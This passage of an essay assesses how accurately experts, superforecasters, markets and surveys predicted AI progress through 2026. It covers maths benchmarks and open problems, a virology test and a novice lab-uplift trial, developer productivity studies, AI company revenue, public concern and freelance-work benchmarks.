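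Yudkowsky gave gold in 2025 at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result is at least one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, which isn't much. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky. The AI systems did not solve the sixth problem, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

By the summer of 2025, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was much less surprising than it would have been in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that models released before the contest could already do part of what gold required. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem of medium difficulty in a test that kept the best of four attempts, and earned much of the credit on two easier ones. The forecasters of 2022 had mostly misjudged three years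 of steady improvement, which is enough to explain their error without a sudden leap in July 2025.

### FrontierMath

The next test was FrontierMath (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), a set of hundreds of original problems from the major branches of modern mathematics. A typical problem takes an expert hours or days, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025, asked respondents to forecast the best score by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. For the last date, Murphy and colleagues report medians of 75% for experts and 50% for the public. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. The hardest of the three tiers makes up a quarter of the problems, so a model that solved everything in the two easier tiers and nothing in the hardest would score 75%.

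According to Todd, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. It therefore passed both the experts' and the public's median forecasts for the end of 2030 more than four years early. In log-odds, the best score is so far 1.65 above the experts' median and 2.75 above the public's, and neither gap can shrink because the best score to date can't fall.

Todd recalls predicting 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP's question did not include that date, and the 32% may well have been Todd's answer for 1 January 2026. If so, it should be compared with 40%, which gives a log-odds miss of +0.35. Comparing it with 94% because of a one-year error in the date would give a miss of +3.5.

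The 94% is not yet a formal resolution, because LEAP counts only the three tiers as they stood in April 2025. Leaked problems could also have raised scores, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. But leaks can't explain the theorems that AI proved in the same year, which had no known answers to leak.

Forecasters had not always underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey, taken about a year ahead, almost exactly matched the 40.7% that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives for the end of 2025. It did so only because low forecasts made before the o3 announcement offset high ones made after it. The median of the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was higher,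 at 65.7%, and even their lower quartile of 52% was above the outcome.

These overestimates show that people do not always expect too little of AI in mathematics. The big underestimate was of progress in 2026. In December 2024, traders on the prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave about a 20% chance to a score of 80% by the end of 2026, and considered 2028 the most likely year. Progress then accelerated, as the log-odds of the record score rose by about 1.0 between April and December 2025 and by about 3.2 in the following nine months. A forecaster who had correctly measured the pace of 2025 and assumed it would continue would still have predicted too low a score.

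### Open problems

Forecasts about open problems were much further off. The best-known targets are the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them before AI became involved.

The longest estimate came from AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of a survey of people who have published at leading AI conferences. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer, as Todd gives it, was about 2054. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew a much earlier median from 17 forecasters, although its conditions were strict. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) used a looser question, which also counted substantial help from AI:

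| Forecasters | When asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 |
| 17 users of Metaculus | From October 2024 | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| 277 experts (LEAP) | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

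Wording can't explain all of the spread, since the strictest question produced an earlier date than the AI Impacts survey. Who answered probably mattered more. Within LEAP, however, experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers as groups, while individuals disagreed. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 50% or more by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

AI worked on less famous problems before these. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of questions Paul Erdős posed. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped modern methods would resolve the obscure questions and leave a hard core to "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". When he built the site, working with a language model on the mathematics itself still seemed a distant possibility.

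In mid-May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved an important conjecture, the unit distance conjecture of 1946. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart. Many mathematicians considered the disproof the most significant AI result up to then. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

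On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the first Millennium problem solved by AI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents in the work. The proof took 88 hours. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and running the check took another 17.

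The result is therefore proved, but the Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize. The remaining dispute is about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year, with extensive help from AI models, and made a breakthrough in August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI launched its agents in September after hearing rumours of a solution. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's working sessions and says he got no answer. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. The dispute hardly affects LEAP's question, because the pair's own work also depended heavily on AI. It matters more for the Metaculus question,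 which requires an AI to have worked independently.

According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The Navier–Stokes result came less than two years after a survey in which researchers' median forecast was three decades away. We can't calculate their surprisal from that median, because we don't know what probability they gave to 2026. LEAP's experts had given a 10% chance of a solution by 2027, which corresponds to a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Todd had given 7% by December 2027, or 3.8 bits, and calls the estimate "woefully off".

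Some of LEAP's low forecasts may have reflected the prize rules. Many sceptical forecasters pointed out that the two-year wait made a prize by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. The one earlier award came more than seven years after the solution appeared. If LEAP's organisers wait for the Clay Institute's verdict, the 2027 question could even resolve as no. But a delay of two or even seven years hardly matters for a 2040 deadline, and the median expert still gave a 40% chance that AI would not have contributed to a solution by then. Most of that doubt must have been about AI or the problems themselves.

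### The expected gap between tests and discoveries

Many forecasters believed that solving problems with known answers was a different skill from discovering new mathematics. One mathematician on LEAP's panel wrote that known techniques can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up whole careers. Other sceptics thought that Millennium problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or an entirely new kind of AI. Todd also expected a gap between solving FrontierMath's difficult problems and producing "genuinely novel insights".

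There were reasons to expect models to be better at finding answers than at writing proofs. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that FrontierMath uses only problems with an easily checked answer, such as an integer or a matrix. It argues that student competitions of that kind usually require different skills from proof-based competitions or a mathematician's work. A model might recognise the type of problem and reach the right number without being able to prove anything.

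LEAP's forecasts give a rough idea of how large a gap the experts expected between a high FrontierMath score and a Millennium result. Their median forecast had FrontierMath at 75% by the end of 2030. They gave a Millennium result a 20% chance for 2030 and a 60% chance for 2040, and a straight line between the two reaches 50% in mid-2038, seven and a half years after the FrontierMath date. AI had passed both marks by September 2026, so the Millennium result came about twelve years before the experts' even-odds date. A little over four of those years came from underestimating progress on the benchmark, and the rest came from the expected gap. The calculation is crude, since the two questions came from different surveys and 75% is an arbitrary mark, but the expected gap still looks like the larger mistake.

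LEAP's organisers could have measured this assumption directly with a conditional question about how likely a Millennium result would be within a year of AI scoring 90% on FrontierMath. A very low estimate would have recorded the assumption before events tested it.

The sceptics may still have been partly right about AI. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a separate set of unsolved problems, says that even AI's most impressive contributions had so far consisted of applying known techniques. One LEAP expert had said nearly the same, but added that top mathematicians would find such results very easy. The unit distance result, which had eluded mathematicians for 80 years, is strong evidence against that second claim. If the Navier–Stokes proof also turns out to rest on known techniques, then the forecasters were mainly wrong about mathematics, because they underestimated how many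 famous problems a persistent and well-read solver could settle without new theory.

The evidence available in 2025 was also mixed. In January, the head of Google DeepMind said the company and its partners were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and gave a timeline of "a year or year and a half". This timeline proved only slightly optimistic, although a competitor published the solution. In June, the president of the Clay Institute said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. LEAP's optimists frequently cited the DeepMind statement, while the pessimists generally ignored or dismissed it. Distrust of company announcements, though often sensible, led people in this case to discount a specific and checkable prediction.

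### Automatic checking

Forecasters may also have overlooked how easily a computer can check mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. This is slow and expensive if a person has to grade the attempts. In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with the correct one, or Lean can check a whole proof, so a company can run the cycle millions of times.

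Comparing answers works only if somebody already knows the answer. One LEAP forecaster similarly doubted that the methods used to train models to expert level would take them beyond it, because training needs problems that come with a way to reward success. But Lean can confirm a proof of a statement that no human has proved, so in principle a model can keep learning from problems that humans haven't solved. That would also narrow the gap between doing well on tests and making discoveries.

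The evidence that forecasters underrated verifiability is weaker than the evidence for the expected gap. LEAP's optimists often mentioned that mathematics is verifiable, and the summary of the pessimists' reasons contains no reply to this point. That fits the explanation, but people who already expect fast progress tend to list reasons for it, so verifiability may not be why the optimists expected it. The pessimists may also have known that computers can check proofs but doubted that AI would find any worth checking.

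It is also uncertain how much automatic checking contributed to the 2026 results. According to OpenAI, the agents working on Navier–Stokes reached their solution before it was translated into Lean, so Lean confirmed the proof but did not guide the final search for it. OpenAI says it decided to try the problem partly because of a "step change in performance" in its internal model, but this does not explain what caused the change. Automatic checking may have been essential in training that model, or larger models and more computing power may have mattered more.

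Comparing areas within mathematics would be a better test. If checking drives progress, AI should advance fastest where proofs are easiest to put into Lean or where a program can test a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems can't yet settle this, because it includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify, which is also why its pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory. To separate the two explanations, an organiser could pair these problems with equally hard ones whose solutions only a human expert can judge, and ask forecasters to predict AI's results on both.

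## Have forecasters predicted AI's practical effects any better?

Forecasters have not consistently predicted AI's practical effects any better, and they have guessed both too high and too low. In 2025, they expected AI to help novices in a laboratory and experienced programmers much more than it did. They also expected more public worry about technology than polls showed. But they badly underestimated how much money AI companies would take in.

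In two studies of biological risk, forecasters first underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test, then overestimated how well novices would do with AI's help.

### A virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or an AI model can troubleshoot virology experiments. For its study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median answer was after 2030, according to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

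The forecasters were off by at least five years, but they may have overrated the virologists rather than underrated AI. The institute measured the virologists only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to guess both how well the human team would do and how fast AI would improve. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the test, even on questions from their own specialties.

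The same respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched the top team of virologists by early 2026. AI has since done so, but experts' current estimate of the annual risk could differ from 1.5%. An expert who gave both median answers could have thought such early success at most 20% likely (0.3 ÷ 1.5). That expert would also have seen it as a sign that AI in general was improving faster than expected, and the extra risk may partly reflect that.

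A later survey gives another reason for doubt. After the o3 result, the institute surveyed 77 people for the laboratory study described below, and their median estimate of the probability of a similar event was still 0.3%. The panels differed, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. But the later question also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate.

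The experts' conditional forecasts also look inconsistent. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, slightly lower than if AI scored well on the test. Yet giving that many people the ability to make a virus should be far more dangerous than answering virology questions well. The medians are imprecise, so the order may be accidental, but the experts do not seem to have distinguished much between AI passing a test and AI changing what people can do. They did expect safeguards to work, as their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

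### A laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 the non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. The table gives the medians from Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the planning assumption and results from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*:

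| Source of the figure | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecast for people without AI was not clearly wrong. If their true chance of success had been 12%, there would have been about a 9% chance that five or fewer of the 76 succeeded. But a 27% chance of success for people with AI would have meant about 21 successes on average, with about a one-in-a-million chance of four or fewer. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% would have meant about 12.

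Forecasters also overestimated the benefit of AI in percentage points, but the trial doesn't show whether they overestimated it as a ratio. Their medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points. The result was a loss of 1.4 points, with a 95% range from about −10 to +7, which excludes the predicted gain. The medians also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI doubled novices' chances.

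The virologists' medians imply a ratio of only 1.33. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists, who did worst at predicting the success rates, may therefore have come closest on AI's relative effect. Parry and colleagues tested four comparisons between groups and found none statistically significant, although the order of the groups stayed the same in over 75% of random resamplings.

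The team that ran the trial had made the same mistake as the forecasters. It chose the number of participants expecting many more of them to succeed, so at the actual success rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were much harder for novices than expert advice and a pilot had suggested, although on one task people without AI did much better than the team had expected.

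Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each one. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from mid-2025 AI, but weak evidence against a modest one. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI helped novices substantially with work done on a computer.

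Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### What forecasters learned from the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down, but 26 of 65 is only 40%. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not have caused all the changes.

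Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median forecast fell from 0.18% before the trial to 0.10% afterwards. They had started lower than the full group, but the difference was small compared with the spread of forecasts. Before the trial, the middle half of all forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Much of the disagreement about biological risk must therefore be about something other than how many novices can complete laboratory tasks with AI.

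The survey also asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast of the risk of an outbreak in that scenario was 0.7%. The same group had originally put the risk at 0.3%, even though they expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed in 2025. One explanation is that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the imagined trial, but only about twice as likely in the original forecasts. Another is that people give higher estimates when a question draws their attention to a danger, which may also have happened in the virology-test survey.

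After learning the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. If the forecasters assumed that AI would hardly improve in a year, they may have overcorrected. They may also have thought that the main obstacle was physical skill, which better AI answers would do little to overcome. Repeating the trial would help show which view is right.

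### Experienced programmers

METR's trial of software developers is the clearest case of people expecting too much from AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who chose 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

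| Source of the figure | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, which rules out all three forecasts. The experts' errors are hard to attribute to ignorance of the setting, because the researchers had told them about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. The researchers had also offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. The experts may have relied on results like those of earlier experiments, which found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster on set coding exercises.

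The developers' predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed, and months of using it didn't correct the mistake. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. The developers therefore had no direct way to notice the slowdown, whereas a forecaster who predicts a benchmark score learns the answer when someone publishes the score.

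The result applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped so little partly because the developers already knew the code well. They warn that AI might greatly help people who are starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one. The 24% saving that developers had predicted for early 2025 is well within the original group's interval, so they may have been right about the size of the benefit but several months too early.

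METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not join the experiment, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. These refusals removed the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, so the more useful AI becomes, the more this kind of trial understates its benefit. Scoring forecasts of AI's effect on programmers requires a study design that avoids this problem.

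*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and developer. The overall estimate was about 20% after giving more weight to the kinds of task and developer that may have been missing. The reanalysis deliberately favoured high values to test how much selection could matter, so 20% isn't a best guess.

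Surveys avoid the problem of task selection, but people can again misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been in the first trial. If the only way to score the 2027 forecast is to survey the same people again, the score will only measure how well they predicted their own opinions.

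### OpenAI's risk ratings

AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked about four possible increases in OpenAI's risk ratings. Respondents thought two were more likely than not, those for cybersecurity and autonomy, and Epoch AI counts both as having happened. They gave a higher persuasion rating a 40% chance, but OpenAI dropped that category along with its old framework, so nobody can score the forecast.

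The miss concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where respondents had given only a 30% chance of a "high" rating. A model could earn that rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by enabling anyone with basic training to create a known one. Many respondents argued that truly new threats were unlikely. Epoch AI thinks they were right but underestimated how much models could help non-experts. It judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the second condition.

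The laboratory trial complicates that explanation. It tested something close to the second condition, with models from mid-2025, and found no significant benefit. GPT-5.2 came later and was more capable, so both findings can be correct. But a company's rating is a judgment about risk, which the company may make without a trial on people. Respondents could have been right that AI gave novices little practical help in 2025 and still have lost points by misjudging how OpenAI would rate its models.

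Some respondents also expected OpenAI to understate the danger to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI points out that this can't explain much, since the same incentive applied to the two ratings that respondents predicted correctly.

### Revenue

Survey respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue more than any other outcome. It reached $30.4 billion, against a median forecast of $16 billion. Only 58% of the 111 valid 80% ranges contained the outcome, the lowest share for any question. People who forecast benchmarks accurately made this mistake too. Cotra, who came third overall, predicted about $17 billion.

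The out-of-date starting figure explains part of the miss, but respondents also assumed too low a growth rate, though their assumption was reasonable at the time. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024, so respondents who expected it to double or triple in 2025 were predicting similar or slightly slower growth. Instead, revenue more than quadrupled. Companies of that size seldom even double their revenue in a year, so faster growth had no obvious precedent.

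On Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), the last estimate from 13 forecasters was $29.8 billion, which was almost exactly right. The last estimate from nine forecasters on another version of the question was $18.2 billion, probably because fewer of them kept updating.

Forecasts for the end of 2026 can't be scored yet, but recent figures give a good idea of how they will turn out. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in late November, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $50 billion. Together they total about $131 billion, and xAI would add little.

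| Forecast | Companies | Predicted revenue | Latest or actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters, end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | about $131 billion |
| Cotra, end of 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | slightly over $131 billion |
| Todd, end of 2026 | Leading AI companies | $225 billion | about $131 billion, if Todd meant the same companies |
| AI 2027, September 2026 | The largest AI company | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

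By July, revenue had reached $100 billion, already more than the superforecasters had predicted. Even the AI 2027 scenario put the largest company's revenue at little more than half of Anthropic's actual revenue. Todd's other forecasts were mostly too low, but this one will probably prove too high, because revenue would have to grow by about 70% in the last month of the year to reach it.

Cotra's range was wide, from $60 billion at the 20th percentile to $300 billion at the 80th, and the latest figure is well inside it. However, the median of $110 billion may reflect a mistake. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described it as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with the previous year's growth, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

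A simple trend line has predicted the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI well so far. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Anthropic began the year at about $9 billion and OpenAI at about $21 billion. Eleven months of growth at those rates gives $74 billion and $65 billion, a total of $139 billion, which is 6% above the latest combined figure. Epoch AI had called this an aggressive way to forecast because companies' growth usually slows as they get larger. Both companies also reportedly expected to grow more slowly than the trend. The close match is partly luck, since Anthropic grew faster than its trend and OpenAI grew more slowly, which made the error in the total smaller.

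Epoch AI also used the trends to predict when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. The long-run trend pointed to mid-2026. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have delayed the crossover to December 2026. Anthropic was clearly ahead by the end of July 2026, at $65 billion against a little over $40 billion, so the December date, based on the apparent slowdown, was too late.

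OpenAI's own staff were too optimistic about the later months. Landymore, citing a Wall Street Journal source, reports that revenue had stayed flat since September and was 20% lower than the company had hoped. That implies a target of a little over $60 billion.

The totals are less reliable than they look. According to You and Bye, when customers use the models through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, but Parekh still gave a figure of about $70 billion in late November. An organiser who used Parekh's figure would resolve the question about $20 billion too high.

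Forecasts of how much people use AI at work have a similar weakness. Most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the real figure as 5.7%. Their forecast may have been too low only because LEAP had shown them a starting value of 2%, which researchers later revised to 4.1%. If the 5.7% belongs to the revised series, the share grew by about 40%, and panelists overestimated its growth by predicting that it would double.

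### Public concern

AI Digest's respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the actual figure was 0.625%. According to Epoch AI, some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Many others seem to have chosen a round number without much thought. Staff of the AI Futures Project were more accurate than most respondents, although they expect AI to transform society soon.

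The size of the miss depends on which months you count. Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that 1% of people gave this answer in December 2025 alone, which would make the forecast double the actual figure rather than triple. In a poll of about a thousand people, 1% is ten people, so a monthly figure can easily move by half.

The question may also be a poor measure of concern, because it doesn't count people who have become very worried about AI but worry even more about prices or immigration. Cotra would have preferred to track where AI ranks among all issues, but knew of no regular poll that did. The miss therefore shows that forecasters overestimated how many people would put technology first, and is weaker evidence of how worried people were. For December 2026, Cotra predicted 2% again, with a 20th percentile of 1% and an 80th of 7%.

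### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do work that somebody has paid for, such as architectural plans, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the one a professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

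Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* had thought a result like this quite possible. At one point, their prices implied about a 50% chance that the best score at the end of 2026 would be under 30%, an 18% chance that it would be from 30% to 40%, and about a one-in-three chance that it would be higher. A final score of 41.3% would therefore be above their median but not very surprising. The prices probably date from before the 15.8% result, because they still implied a 6% chance of a final score under 10%. If so, a tenfold rise in the score was in the middle of the wide range the traders expected.

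The market has not resolved. It counts only scores published by the Center for AI Safety or its partner Scale AI, and it excludes AI systems that cost more than the person they replace. AI Digest's 2026 survey includes the same question, so a larger group's forecasts will be available for comparison after the year ends.

Part of the rise came from changes in the test set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models better software and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Forecasters therefore had to predict how the testers would run the models as well as how good the models would be. The choice of judge matters even more. An AI judge that the center tried approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges approved 6.3%. If the center had switched to the cheaper AI judge, a forecast of 6% would have looked much too low.

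### Jobs and economic growth

The score on freelance projects doesn't show how many clients hire AI instead of a person. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and there has been none. They deserve some credit, particularly those who also expected rapid technical progress. But a forecast of no change is easy to get right over a year or two, when companies are still learning to use a technology.

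The harder forecasts are for 2030 and later. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected predictions from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, above standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast for the change in US employment is +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035.

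These forecasts will be hard to score as predictions about AI. A recession or a change in immigration could easily move employment by more than 0.5%, so even a perfect match in 2030 would be weak evidence that forecasters had understood AI's effect. A better test would be to forecast employment in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to similar but less exposed ones.

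## Who predicts best?

No group of people has predicted best on every kind of question about AI. Experts predicted the benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament more accurately than superforecasters did, but superforecasters came closer to the novices' success rates in the laboratory trial. AI models have recently matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. In two small comparisons, they also predicted the results of AI research better than specialists did.

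### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so their accuracy can be compared. Of the 172 questions, the 38 that have resolved concerned biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations of participants' scores, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Part of that gap may come from effort, since the participants had months to research and discuss the questions.

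Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, but on different subjects:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
| Average probability given to four AI results | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened |

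Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in every row. This made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slow, and less accurate about AI. Superforecasters averaged 3.7 bits of surprisal on the four AI results, and experts averaged 2.2. It therefore makes sense to look at the AI questions separately when deciding whom to ask about AI, although four closely related results are limited evidence.

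### Simple rules

Individual participants did not beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Unlikely events can make the no-change rule look better than a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster gives each of them 5%, and the rule gives each 0%. There is a 60% chance that none happens, in which case the rule has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster scores 0.0025. If exactly one happens, the rule's average score is 0.1 and the forecaster's is 0.0925. The forecaster does better in the long run, but the rule wins most of the time. A set of questions on which no rare event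 occurred can't show whether forecasters were right to allow for one.

AI benchmark scores seldom stay the same for a year. Four of the benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey are scored as percentages. Based on the starting values and outcomes that Epoch AI published, a forecast of no change would have missed those four scores by an average of 40 percentage points, or 30 with the updated starting values. The median forecast missed by an average of 10.

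Trend extrapolation is a stronger competitor. It predicted AI companies' revenue well, though it would have badly underestimated FrontierMath scores in 2026. It also needs past results. The MATH benchmark was less than a year old when Steinhardt's contest opened in 2021, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

### Combining forecasts

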